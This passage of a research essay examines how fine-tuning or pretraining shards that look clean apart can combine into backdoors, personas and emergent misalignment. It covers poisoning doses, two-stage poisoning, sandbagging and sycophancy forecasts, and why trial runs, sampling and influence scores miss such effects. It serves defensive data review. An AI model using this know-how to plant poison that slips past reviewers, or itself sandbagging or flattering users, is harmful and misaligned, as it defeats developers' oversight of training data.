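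After training on about 5,000 such examples per place, the models named the right city 56% of the time. They gave the right local food a probability of 57% when the four wrong options came from neighbouring countries, compared with 20% for guessing. A model asked to name a city may well answer "Paris" regardless of the code name in the question, so the team also measured how often each name came up across all code names. The correct answers came up more often than that baseline.

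For comparison, the researchers put up to 200 of the relevant documents into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that had not trained on them. It did no better than its baseline, which suggests that a language model can read documents and miss something that it would learn by training on them. This result probably doesn't hold for current models. The researchers didn't let GPT-3.5 reason step by step, and a current model that could do so would have little trouble identifying Paris.

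Another of their tasks is closer to a pure combination effect. Each document states whether the sum of several hidden variables, each 0 or 1, is odd or even. If all values are equally likely at the start, one document leaves 0 and 1 equally likely for each variable. Models trained on the full set gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

None of this measures a combination effect, because Treutlein and colleagues left open how many documents a model needs. The effect would also depend on how the documents are split. If each shard held the distances to one known city, City 50337 (Paris) could be anywhere on a ring around that city, and no shard would identify it alone. A random split of the same documents into ten shards would give each about 500 examples for Paris, which is enough information to locate it, though a model might not learn it from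 so few. Real shards are usually split by source, so they may well be closer to the first case.

Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to do this with anything dangerous, because that would take much more complex reasoning. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared, so their conclusion may not hold for later models.

### A persona from ninety answers

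*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025) describes the harmful version of this experiment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that match Hitler's biography. One answer gives Wagner as a favourite composer, which is harmless by itself because many people like Wagner. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format, and the training set also included 3,000 ordinary examples written by the model itself.

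Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on the same data. When the prompt asked for the unusual format, which acts as the trigger, 31% of answers to "What is your name?" included "Hitler", and 11% of answers to a set of general questions were misaligned. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally.

A reviewer needs to know what happens when a model trains on only part of the data. Clarke and colleagues mention that a model trained on the 90 answers without the 3,000 ordinary examples also adopted the persona, even without the trigger. A shard containing all 90 answers would therefore fail its trial run, and more obviously than the combined data would. This test doesn't show what would happen if the 90 answers were spread over ten shards, and no published experiment seems to have trained on only some of them. *Consistency Training Along the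 Transformer Stack* (2026) uses similar sets of innocuous facts for 44 personas and varies how many facts the model sees, but it puts them in the prompt instead of training on them.

The combination effect here is an inference too, though a rough calculation with invented numbers makes it plausible. Suppose the model treats every answer as evidence about who is speaking. It starts with odds of one in a million that the speaker is Hitler, and each fact multiplies those odds by four. After five facts the probability is 0.1%, and after ten it is 51%. Two shards with five facts each would both look clean, but a model trained on both would adopt the persona about half the time.

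In log-odds, this example has no interaction, because each shard adds the same 6.9. Changing the scale hardly altered the forecast in the earlier two-shard example, but it alters the forecast greatly here because the baseline is so close to zero. Knowing the right scale still doesn't help much, because a reviewer would have to tell a rate of 0.0001% from one of 0.1% to use it, and a test with 440 prompts would probably show no harmful answers in either case.

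### Doses too small to show

The persona facts differ from one another but all suggest the same persona, so their effect depends partly on how many there are. In other cases, the effect depends only on the amount of data. *Connecting the Dots* includes a harmless example, a task in which each training document reports a single flip of a biased coin. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% reliability, takes at least 122 flips, and it doesn't matter which ones. The team could tell which coin a model had trained on from the probabilities it gave for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models.

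The best evidence on harmful doses comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), which the last section discussed. They pretrained 72 models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. Each poisoned document turned into gibberish after a trigger phrase, and they tested whether the trained model did the same. This backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100.

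For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Halving or doubling the clean data for the smaller models made little difference. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also largely determined the outcome, even with a hundred times as much clean data.

Suppose that five shards each contain 100 such documents. A trial run on any one shard would repeat the 100-document condition, which failed, while training on all five would repeat the 500-document condition, which worked. Nobody has run this experiment with actual shards, but we can infer the combination effect from the doses that Souly and colleagues tested. The trial runs would have less clean data than the main run, but the amount of clean data hardly matters here.

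This is accumulation, not complementarity, because the documents are interchangeable: another 100 from the first shard's source would have the same effect as the second shard. In the German experiment with Qwen3-8B, by contrast, more poison could not replace the clean lists. A reviewer who finds a harmful pair can test for accumulation by replacing the second shard with more data of the first kind and checking whether the harm remains.

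The interaction degree can make accumulation look more complicated than it is. A union of shards scores 1 if the backdoor works and 0 if it doesn't. If 200 documents are also too few (Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250), any three of the five shards are enough. In the expansion, the terms for single shards and pairs are then zero, each of the ten triples has a term of +1, each of the five sets of four has −3, and the set of all five has +6. The degree is therefore five, even though whether the backdoor works depends only on the number of poisoned documents.

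Small trial runs can miss the poisoning for the same reason. A random tenth of a union with 500 poisoned documents contains about 50 of them, well below the number that failed to poison a model, even though the proportion is the same. A limit on the proportion of suspicious documents, such as 0.01%, gives no protection either.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a person would notice a page of gibberish if they opened it. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and they didn't test whether the backdoor survives the training that normally follows pretraining.

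### Data for different training stages

A chat model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns from example answers, and then preference training, where it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. The data for the two stages often comes from different suppliers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when someone tampers with a small share of the data in both stages and the developer, unaware of this, trains the model as normal. To separate the effects, they trained models with poisoned data in only one stage or in both, then tested the final model for a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests.

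In one form of preference training, a separate reward model learns to score answers, and the chat model then trains to get high scores. In experiments, poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect on the final model, but poisoning both produced a working backdoor.

The other form trains the chat model directly on the pairs. Poison in the first stage alone again had no effect on the final model, because clean preference training suppressed the backdoor. Poison in the second stage alone could succeed, but it needed a larger dose than when the first stage was also poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues call this case "additive", meaning that splitting a fixed amount of poison across the stages works better than putting it all in one. This differs from the sense used in an additive forecast, which would count the first-stage poison as zero.

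The smallest of the four models tested resisted the attack on the reward-model version, yet the paper labels its main grid of results for that version with the same model's name and describes the attack as largely succeeding there, so it's unclear which model the grid represents. The clear cases of two poisoned datasets working together also came when one party had chosen both. When separate parties used different triggers, the later poison dominated, and there was little sign that the two reinforced each other. An accidental combination of this kind therefore seems less likely.

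Some of the poisoned examples openly contained harmful answers, so they weren't harmless to read, either. The result shows that a trial run can miss the poisoning, because a team that tests its own stage with clean data in all the others can correctly report that nothing happened.

The notation v(S) specifies only which shards are in the set, but here the score also depends on the stage in which the model sees each one. Approval of a shard for fine-tuning in one pipeline does not apply to a pipeline with different preference data.

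### When clean data dilutes the harm

Adding clean data often reduces the effect of poisoned data, as people expect. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study of preference training in which poisoned data failed to produce a general backdoor when it made up less than about 5% of the total. Souly and colleagues found that a long run of training on clean data after the poisoning slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

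Mixing harmless data into harmful data can also hide the harm without removing it. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, models fine-tuned on insecure code give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time.

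They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 25.0% when 90% of the training data was insecure code and 22.3% when only 20% was. A small amount of clean data almost eliminated the misalignment on ordinary prompts, but even a large amount barely reduced it on prompts that resembled the bad data. A reviewer who used only the ordinary questions would conclude that dilution had worked.

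Their recipe experiment had a similar result, with clean data that resembled the harmful data much more closely. The training set contained poisonous fish recipes and safe recipes without fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Mixing in clean data does not always suppress misalignment, even on ordinary prompts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that mixing unrelated chat data into misaligned financial, medical and sports datasets reduced misalignment slightly in some cases and never eliminated it. The choice of misaligned dataset mattered far more than whether chat data was mixed in. Insecure code may be easier to separate from chat than bad advice, which already looks like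 chat, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Whether clean data helps can depend on what it covers. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on 1,000 answers that recommend keeping or sharing data where this is appropriate, for example to let other scientists reproduce a result. The models then gave similar advice about private data, such as that of an app's users. Their rate of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

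Every training example is fine in its own context, but the harm comes from one kind of data generalising badly rather than from an interaction between shards. A trial run on the shard containing that data would expose the problem if the test included privacy questions. Scores on general alignment tests barely changed.

Bakman and colleagues tried to repair the models by adding general safety examples to the training set. Adding up to 4,000, four times the number of original examples, did not reliably help, but adding 50 good answers to privacy questions returned the rate to about its starting level.

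In homeopathic learning, the clean data that most resembles the poison does the most damage, but here a few well-matched examples remove the harm. This is probably because the two sets of data match different things. The 50 answers show the right behaviour on the test questions themselves. The clean number lists match the training task, and none of them shows the model answering Michael's ordinary questions in English.

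The repair is itself a negative interaction. For Qwen3-8B, the misaligned rate was 0.2% before training and 15.3% after it, so if the 50 examples have no effect alone, the pair term is about −15 points. v also isn't monotone here, because removing the 50 examples as off-topic would bring the harm back.

### The mechanisms compared

The table leaves out dilution, where the harmful part usually shows its effect alone. The stages row describes the version with a reward model.

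| Mechanism | What each part shows alone | What the whole shows | Combination effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clues to a hidden fact | One distance leaves a ring of possible places, and one odd-or-even sum reveals no single value | Models name the hidden city 56% of the time | Inferred |
| Biographical answers | Each answer is innocuous to read, but trial runs on a few answers are missing | With the trigger, 31% of answers to "What is your name?" include "Hitler" | Inferred |
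| Small doses of one poison | 100 poisoned documents produce no working backdoor | 250 or 500 produce one | Measured for doses, not for actual shards |
| Poison in two training stages | Poison in either stage has almost no effect on the final model | Poison in both produces a working backdoor | Measured |

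## Forecasting behaviour by reading the data

A reviewer's least demanding option is to read the shards before training on anything. A human or AI reader can find out what the answers contain, how common each pattern is, and which prompt features go with which kinds of answer. These findings don't establish how a particular model will generalise, so any claim about the trained model's behaviour is still a forecast.

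### Row by row, or all together

In row-level reading, the reader judges each example on its own and assesses a shard by counting its bad rows. In dataset-level reading, the reader judges the set as a whole and can use proportions, repetition and contrasts, which no single row contains.

The Hitler data from the last section shows why this matters. Its 3,090 rows include 90 biographical answers, each of which would pass a row-level check. But a random sample of 200 rows would contain about six of them, all in the same unusual format. A reader who noticed the format could search for it and get all 90 in one list, which would probably give the persona away. If the answers came in ten equal shards and the reader saw one shard at a time, the search would find only nine. (This is inference, since nobody seems to have tested readers on that data.)

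Both kinds of reading fail on some data. The GPT-4o judge found no links to Reagan in the data from Wang and colleagues, even though its prompt explained that models can pick up traits from hidden signals and listed themes to watch for, such as deregulation and folksy storytelling. With the number lists that teach German, a dataset-level reader could notice that the name Michael appears in only one shard, but ordinary sources have similar quirks, and nothing in the lists suggests German.

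### A benchmark for forecasts

*Alignment Forecasting*, by Chen and colleagues, is the largest test of whether anyone can predict misbehaviour from the training data. Each question in their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, concerns a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will clearly increase the failure. The benchmark has over 5,000 questions, drawn from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

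Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 answers that show one failure in one field, such as sycophantic business advice. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and GPT-5 kept only those that showed the failure but that a safety reviewer would not flag. Six more datasets contain correct answers to factual questions. The other 16 come from two public fine-tuning collections, Dolci and UltraChat. Some of these are clean, and in the rest, failure examples make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the rows.

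To label a triple, the team gave the model their multiple-choice test before and after fine-tuning. The failure counts as having "emerged" only if the increase passes two gates. It must be statistically significant across the 200 questions (p < 0.05 in a paired Wilcoxon test, which compares each question with itself). The average increase must also exceed a floor:

floor = μ + Kσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change in the same model's score after fine-tuning on the six harmless question-and-answer sets. The team chose K for each model so that no more than about 5% of harmless runs would cross the floor. Without a floor, a rise of half a percentage point could count. Even with the floor, about 15% of the emerged triples from non-benign data rise by less than one point on average.

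The final test used 426 triples that pair the five most capable models with nine datasets, none of which the forecasters had trained on. The failure emerged in 95 of them, or 22%. Always answering "no" would be right 78% of the time, so plain accuracy is a poor measure. The team instead reported balanced accuracy, on a version of the test with equal numbers of both outcomes, and AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a random triple where the failure emerged gets a higher forecast than a random triple where it didn't, and guessing gives 0.5.

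Seventeen frontier language models were shown 100 rows of the data and asked directly for a forecast. Their AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.65. GPT-5.6 Sol's balanced accuracy was 48.8%, slightly worse than chance. Showing 200 or 350 rows didn't help either of the two models tested this way. The models to be fine-tuned had an AUROC of 0.448 when forecasting their own behaviour. The benchmark didn't include human forecasters, so it's unclear whether an expert would do better.

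### Four signals and a logistic regression

Chen and colleagues got better results by splitting the forecast into four signals and combining them with a logistic regression, a method they call the decomposed forecaster.

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| α | How often the failure mode emerged in the fine-tuning runs used to fit the forecaster | +0.96 |
| γ | How coherently the data pushes towards this failure mode | −0.50 |
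| B | The highest γ for any of the 16 failure modes | +2.40 |
| b | How often the model picks the misaligned answer before fine-tuning | −0.19 |

Only γ and B require reading the data. GPT-5, acting as an auditor with tools to sample and search it, reads about 100 to 200 of the 1,000 rows and writes a report of up to 200 words on the bad patterns and how common they are. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and a few raw rows, and scores from 0 to 100 how strongly the data pushes towards each failure mode. The team averages five of these scores.

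The forecast, with every signal rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, is:

log-odds of emergence = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

A triple that is average in every respect has log-odds of −1.97, or a 12% chance. Raising both γ and B by one standard deviation brings the log-odds to −0.07, or 48%. Because γ and B are so closely correlated (0.97), the negative weight on γ doesn't show that a higher γ lowers the chance. The forecasts are just as good without γ.

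This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a balanced accuracy of 69.7%. It did far better than asking a frontier model but still got three in ten wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the triples almost as well (AUROC 0.785) when given the same four signals, but its probabilities were further from the outcomes.

A version of the forecaster that uses only α and b, without reading the dataset, gets an AUROC of 0.736, so part of the full version's 0.801 doesn't come from the data. A reviewer usually has one failure in mind and wants to know which datasets would cause it. Reading the data helps more with this, raising the AUROC within a single failure mode from 0.700 to about 0.800. Chen and colleagues describe the forecaster as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model. That may be good enough for a reviewer, who is judging a dataset.

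None of this tests for combination effects. Only one dataset combines two kinds of failure examples, at 25% each in Dolci, but both kinds are bad by design, and the dataset isn't in the final test. A forecaster could miss every combination effect and still score well. If the test had five more emerged triples, all from harmless-looking shards, and the forecaster ranked them below everything else, its AUROC would fall only from 0.801 to 0.761.

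The design suggests that it would miss most of them, though this is inference. B has most of the weight, and it measures corruption that a reader can see. If two shards both look clean, their union will normally look clean too, so B will stay low. The auditor is also told to search for triggers, which are cues that appear with odd answers but not with normal ones. That search could well find the reward-hacking examples that Clarke and colleagues mixed with honest ones, since the same inoculation prompt appears with every bad answer. It would probably not find the German backdoor, because the answers to Michael aren't visibly odd.

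Sampling is only a small problem when the shards are large, because 200 random rows will include plenty from each. It matters more when the harm depends on a few particular rows. A sample of 200 rows from 1,000 has a 20% chance of including any given row, a 4% chance of including a given pair, and about a 0.16% chance of including a given set of four. The auditor can choose to read all 1,000 rows, but a real union may have millions. Souly, Rando and colleagues poisoned pretraining data with 250 documents, and a sample of 200 documents from that data would almost certainly include none of the poisoned ones.

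### Filtering with the forecasts

A forecast for the whole dataset doesn't tell a reviewer which rows to remove. Chen and colleagues gave the forecast and the reasoning behind it to a language model, which judged the rows and removed those that showed the predicted failures. They repeated this until no forecast exceeded its harmless baseline.

They tested the row-judging step on 1,000 rows, half of them harmless, a quarter sycophantic business advice and a quarter sandbagged coding help. Without the forecast, the classifier caught 2% of the sandbagging rows, or 9% with a more neutral prompt. With the forecast, it caught 21%. Knowing what the whole dataset seems to teach helps the classifier judge single rows, but it still missed most of the sandbagging.

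The team then filtered 1,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. On the multiple-choice test, filtering reduced the misalignment from fine-tuning in all four models, by 1.1 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B and by less than 0.3 points for the other three.

A control makes these numbers look weaker. Filtering removed 244 rows, so the team also deleted 244 rows at random. The added misalignment, in percentage points, was:

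| Model | All rows | Forecast-based filtering | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

For every model in the table, random deletion changed the score by more than filtering did, and for GPT-4.1 random deletion also worked better. There was so little misalignment to remove that the benefit of choosing the right rows is hard to separate from the effect of training on a slightly different dataset. Filtering did more when the team made 10% of the rows sycophantic. It then cut the added misalignment by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron.

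It's also unclear whether filtering improves behaviour in conversation. Chen and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one language model holds long conversations with the model under test and another rates how concerning the tested model's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1 scored 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the rows and 2.91 after training on the filtered ones. The difference of 0.04 between the two fine-tuned models is well within the error. On this test, Chen and colleagues claim an advantage only over deleting half the rows at random, which resulted in a score of 3.04.

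This kind of filter may have nothing to remove when an effect comes from a combination of rows, because it drops a row only if that row itself shows the predicted failure. For example, none of the number lists that teach a model German contains any German.

### Injecting the average of the data

Wang and colleagues' task, Data2Behavior, is to predict unintended behaviour before training. Their method uses the untrained model's internal response to the data instead of relying on what a reader can see.

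They run the untrained model on every training example and record its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text at a given layer, at the last token. Averaging over all n examples gives one vector per layer:

h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Then they ask the same untrained model the test questions, while adding a multiple of that average to its hidden state a:

a′ = a + s·h

The scale s sets how strongly they push. (This scale is α in the paper, but α already has another meaning above.) The forecast is the rate of the unwanted behaviour in the resulting answers, and no parameters change at any point.

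Their results for Qwen3-14B, using data that seems unrelated to each target, were mixed:

| Target | Untrained | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The panda and UK forecasts are close. The Reagan forecast gets the direction right but misses most of a very large effect, and the New York City forecast is in the wrong direction. Still, reading the data gave no warning in any of the four cases, so even a rough signal is an improvement.

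The method uses much less GPU time than fine-tuning. For the panda data, it took 449 seconds on Qwen3-14B, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning, and 708 seconds on Gemma-3-12b-it, compared with 7,371. But it needs access to the model's internal states, so an outside reviewer couldn't use it on a closed model.

The size of a forecast depends heavily on s. Wang and colleagues try values from 0 to 8 and keep the largest one at which the model still writes coherently, so the forecast partly reflects how large s can get before the output becomes incoherent. In a test of harmful compliance, fine-tuning on harmless instructions with no safety content raised the rate from 40.75% to 44.85%. The forecast was 46.9% at s = 1, 52.1% at s = 2 and 1.1% at s = 3, where the output was no longer coherent. With instructions that did mention safety topics, subtracting the average twice (s = −2) gave 48.0%, slightly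 more than the 47.25% from adding it twice. If the rise came from what the model learns from the data, subtracting the average should have lowered the rate.

Averaging also causes a problem for combination effects. If shard A has n_A examples with average h_A, and shard B has n_B with average h_B, the average for the union is:

h_AB = (n_A·h_A + n_B·h_B) / (n_A + n_B)

So the union's vector depends only on the two shards' averages and sizes. For 5,000 poisoned number lists and 100,000 clean ones, the poisoned average gets 4.8% of the weight and the clean average gets 95.2%. Adding clean lists moves the vector steadily towards the clean average, and clean lists alone teach no German. In training, however, adding them produced the backdoor. The model's response to the vector isn't linear, so the forecast could peak at some intermediate mix, but there is no particular reason to expect that.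 The method also adds the same vector to every test question, whereas the real behaviour appears only when the user is Michael.

That argument is an inference, and Wang and colleagues leave mixtures of biased and normal data for future work. The method might be more useful on the poisoned shard alone. Training on poisoned lists alone moved the student's internal state slightly towards German, and injection exaggerates weak signals, so it might expose a poisoned shard that passes its own trial run, though nobody seems to have tried this.

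### Forecasts from values and traits

A reviewer may know what a shard is supposed to teach, such as honesty or warmth, and want to know what else it will change. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, 2026) fine-tuned four open models on 49 values, one value at a time, using two training methods, and measured the effect on 66 values. They then tried to predict each effect from how similar the trained and measured values were in the model's representations before fine-tuning.

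Comparing written descriptions of the values barely predicted the real effects. The rank correlation was 0.05, where 1 would mean the right order throughout and 0 no relation. The best methods, which compared the model's internal states on answers that follow a value with those on answers that go against it, reached 0.45. Any method based on similarity can reach at most about 0.89, because it gives the same score to a pair of values in either direction, while the effect of training on the first value on the second can differ from the reverse.

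Language models do no better than this when they forecast from descriptions. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models towards 24 traits, also one at a time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the test definitions but not the results, and its best forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the results. The measured effects of the same training on other models were a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.71. Some side effects were hard to guess. For example, training for cooperation made all three models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

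Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values. They scored each set's coherence as the average similarity between pairs of its values. Models trained on more coherent sets kept to their values better when the conversation already contained a reply that violated them (rank correlation 0.43). This is the only result in this section about parts that the experimenters chose to train together, and it suggests that forecasting can reveal something about how parts interact. But an average over pairs can't represent an effect that needs three values at once, and the values were all meant to be good. The 64 sets are also a small sample of the 13,983,816 ways to choose six values from 49.

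### Checking a forecaster on a union

A reviewer can test whether a forecaster detects combination effects by having it forecast the results of training on each shard, then on the union, and comparing these forecasts with the actual results. The reviewer should collect all the forecasts before the training runs and use the same settings for each, including the same s for the injection method.

In the invented two-shard example, a forecaster that predicts 2%, 3%, 3% and 4% is exactly right about every set except the union, where the measured rate is 40%. It would therefore get a perfect score if it were tested only on the individual shards, even though it forecasts a pair term of 0 points instead of 36.

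The check also needs pairs that don't interact, or a forecaster could pass by predicting a harmful effect for every union. The German number lists provide well-matched cases, because their union produces the backdoor only when the prompts include the names. A forecaster that gives the union the same score with and without the names is missing what determines whether the backdoor appears. Clarke and colleagues have already done the training, so the reviewer would only need to run the forecasts. However, a language model trained on their paper might recognise the example, so a new version with a different name and language would be a fairer test.

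The decomposed forecaster needs a slightly different check because it predicts the probability that a failure will emerge, not the failure's rate, and subtracting those probabilities doesn't give a pair term. The reviewer should look for unions where the failure emerges although it emerged in neither shard, and check whether the forecaster gave them a high probability. The measured rates still matter because a failure only counts as emerging if the increase in its rate crosses a threshold. If the threshold is 1 point and each shard adds 0.7, the union adds 1.4 and crosses it without any interaction between the shards.

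## Scoring examples one at a time with influence functions

A list of numbers from a German-speaking teacher model looks harmless to any reader, but training on it still moves the student model's parameters. An influence function estimates how much each example moves the parameters and how much that changes a chosen behaviour. A reviewer can add up these scores over one shard, or over all the shards combined, without training on them. The sum leaves out interactions between examples, so it can miss a combination effect even if every score is right.

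### From an example to a score

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, ℓᵢ(θ) its loss on example i, and f(θ) a measure of the behaviour, with higher values meaning more harm. The method needs the gradient ∇f, which lists how steeply f changes with each parameter. A count of harmful answers changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so a reviewer would normally replace it with a smooth measure, such as the log-probability of harmful answers written in advance.

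The derivation, which Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, set out in full, starts from a model whose parameters θ̂ minimise the average loss on N examples. Give every example in a new group S a small weight ε, and let θ̂(ε) be the parameters that minimise the new total:

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) + ε Σⱼ ℓⱼ(θ), where i runs over the N old examples and j over S

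At ε = 0 this is the current model, and at ε = 1/N the new examples count as much as the old ones. The gradient of the total is zero at a minimum, whatever ε is. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · (dθ̂/dε) + Σⱼ gⱼ = 0

Here gⱼ is the gradient of the loss on example j, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how strongly the existing data resists movement in each direction. Solving for dθ̂/dε and taking a straight-line step to ε = 1/N gives the estimated shift in the parameters:

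δ_S ≈ −(1/N) H⁻¹ Σⱼ gⱼ

To turn this into a change in behaviour, multiply the shift by the gradient of f:

f(θ̂ + δ_S) − f(θ̂) ≈ ∇f · δ_S = Σⱼ score(j), where score(j) = −(1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹gⱼ

The group's score is the sum of its members' scores because influence functions use two linear approximations, one for how the parameters respond to the examples' weights and one for how the behaviour responds to the parameters. Heo and colleagues point out that the effect of retraining on the group need not equal the sum of its members' individual effects.

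### Where to take the gradients before the main run

The formula assumes a trained model, which the reviewer doesn't have yet. The simplest substitute is the model that the main run will start from. Heo and colleagues instead used a warm-up checkpoint when they selected fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model on a small random sample of the available data, computed all the gradients at that checkpoint, and then trained the final model from the original one. The warm-up took 9.2 GPU-hours, and the gradients for about 270,000 examples took another 22.

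Neither substitute minimises the loss, so H may not have a usable inverse. The usual remedy is to replace H with an approximation that has no negative curvature and add a small constant to it. For a large model, H is also too big to store, so Heo and colleagues treat each layer separately and compress the gradients. These changes all add error to the scores.

The reviewer also has to decide which harmful answers to use for f. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares the gradients of training examples with those of harmful outputs from the fine-tuned model, and finds that insecure code resembles the broader misbehaviour it causes. Those outputs don't exist before the main run, so the reviewer would have to write some or take them from another model.

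### Two scores of zero

Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, both starting at 0, and the behaviour is their product, f = xy. Training on example A raises x by 1, and training on example B raises y by 1. The gradient of f is (y, x), or (0, 0) at the start. Both examples therefore score 0, and their predicted combined effect is 0, but training on both gives f = 1 × 1 = 1.

The scores depend on where the reviewer takes the gradient:

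| Model at which the gradient is taken | Score of A | Score of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained on A and B | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, each score correctly gives the drop in f from removing one example, but the sum of the scores is too large because removing both examples lowers f by only 1. The first and last rows again show the difference between adding a shard on its own and removing it from the union.

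A warm-up on both examples helps if it goes far enough. If it stops a tenth of the way, at x = y = 0.1, the forecast for the end of training is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.19, so a short warm-up would still miss most of the effect. If it stops halfway, the forecast is 0.75.

The clean number lists in the German experiment probably come close to the zero in the first row. Qwen3-8B wrote them itself. When a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, the gradients average out to zero, because the model already gives each answer about as often as it occurs in the data. The total score of the clean shard at the starting model should then be near zero for any behaviour, including speaking German. (This is inference. Filtering the lists disturbs the average a little, and nobody seems to have computed the scores.)

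Guu and colleagues designed *Simfluence* to relax the assumption that the effects of training examples add up. It predicts the loss on a test question after each training step by multiplying the previous loss by one learned number and adding another. It can therefore represent redundancy between examples and the effect of their order. But its only record of earlier training is the current loss. If the model sees one example at a time, and neither A nor B alone changes the loss from its starting value, Simfluence predicts that A followed by B won't change it either.

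### Why the sums often work anyway

The evidence for additive scores is stronger than the product example suggests. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regressions, which are simple classifiers, on five datasets. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training points. They tried to make the approximation fail by choosing groups whose members shared a trait, such as similar features or a large influence on the same test point. Then they removed each group, retrained the model, and compared the real effect with the group's summed scores.

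The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99. Groups with large real effects nearly always had large scores, although the scores were often far off in size and usually underestimated the effect of removal. The method also worked on groups that weren't built for the test, such as the examples written by each crowdworker for a dataset of sentence pairs, where the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86. The most prolific worker's 35,000 examples had a negative score, meaning that removing them should make the classifier worse, and retraining confirmed this.

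A simple average shows where the underestimate comes from. A model that is a single number fitted by least squares equals the mean of its data. For four 0s and four 10s, the mean is 5, and removing the 10s lowers it to 0. The influence estimate of this change is −2.5, half the true value of −5, because the formula doesn't account for each remaining point's weight rising from 1/8 to 1/4.

The estimate errs in the opposite direction when data is added. Starting from the four 0s, the estimated change in the mean from adding four 10s is +10, but the mean rises only to 5. Koh and colleagues likewise say that influence tends to overestimate the effect of added data. That seems reassuring for a reviewer, who would at least get a warning from a forecast that is too high.

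I don't think a reviewer can rely on that, because the overestimate comes from redundancy among the 10s. In the product example, the starting model's scores underestimate the effect of adding the pair, and the scores after training on both overestimate the effect of removing it. Both errors are the reverse of the usual ones. Koh and colleagues also prove that their pattern does not always hold, since a group can have an influence of exactly zero on a test prediction and still have a large effect. They left open whether the pattern extends to neural networks. Even with a rank correlation of 0.95 over 1,700 groups, the forecast could fail completely for a few of them.

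Scores have also had some success with harmful behaviour in language models. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used them to filter datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The misalignment became substantially stronger or weaker depending on which examples they removed. The scores worked best on the model used to compute them and transferred only partly to other models. *Concept Influence* (2026) also ranks examples and checks the ranking by retraining, and reports that some bad examples lead to more misalignment than others of the same kind.

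In both cases the data already contained harmful examples, and the aim was to find the ones that mattered most. Paulo and colleagues also found influential examples using a score based only on harmfulness, without gradients. Finding such examples is useful for cleaning a bad shard, but it provides little evidence about whether scores can detect shards that are harmful only in combination.

### When one shard changes the effect of another

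In the product example, the parameter shifts are exactly right, and scoring examples one at a time fails because the behaviour is curved. The opposite happens in the ridge regression that Clarke and colleagues use to explain homeopathic learning. There the behaviour is exactly linear, since it is just L, the part of the trait that the student associates with the trigger. But the clean lists change how far the poisoned lists move L, so scoring each list separately gets the parameter shifts wrong.

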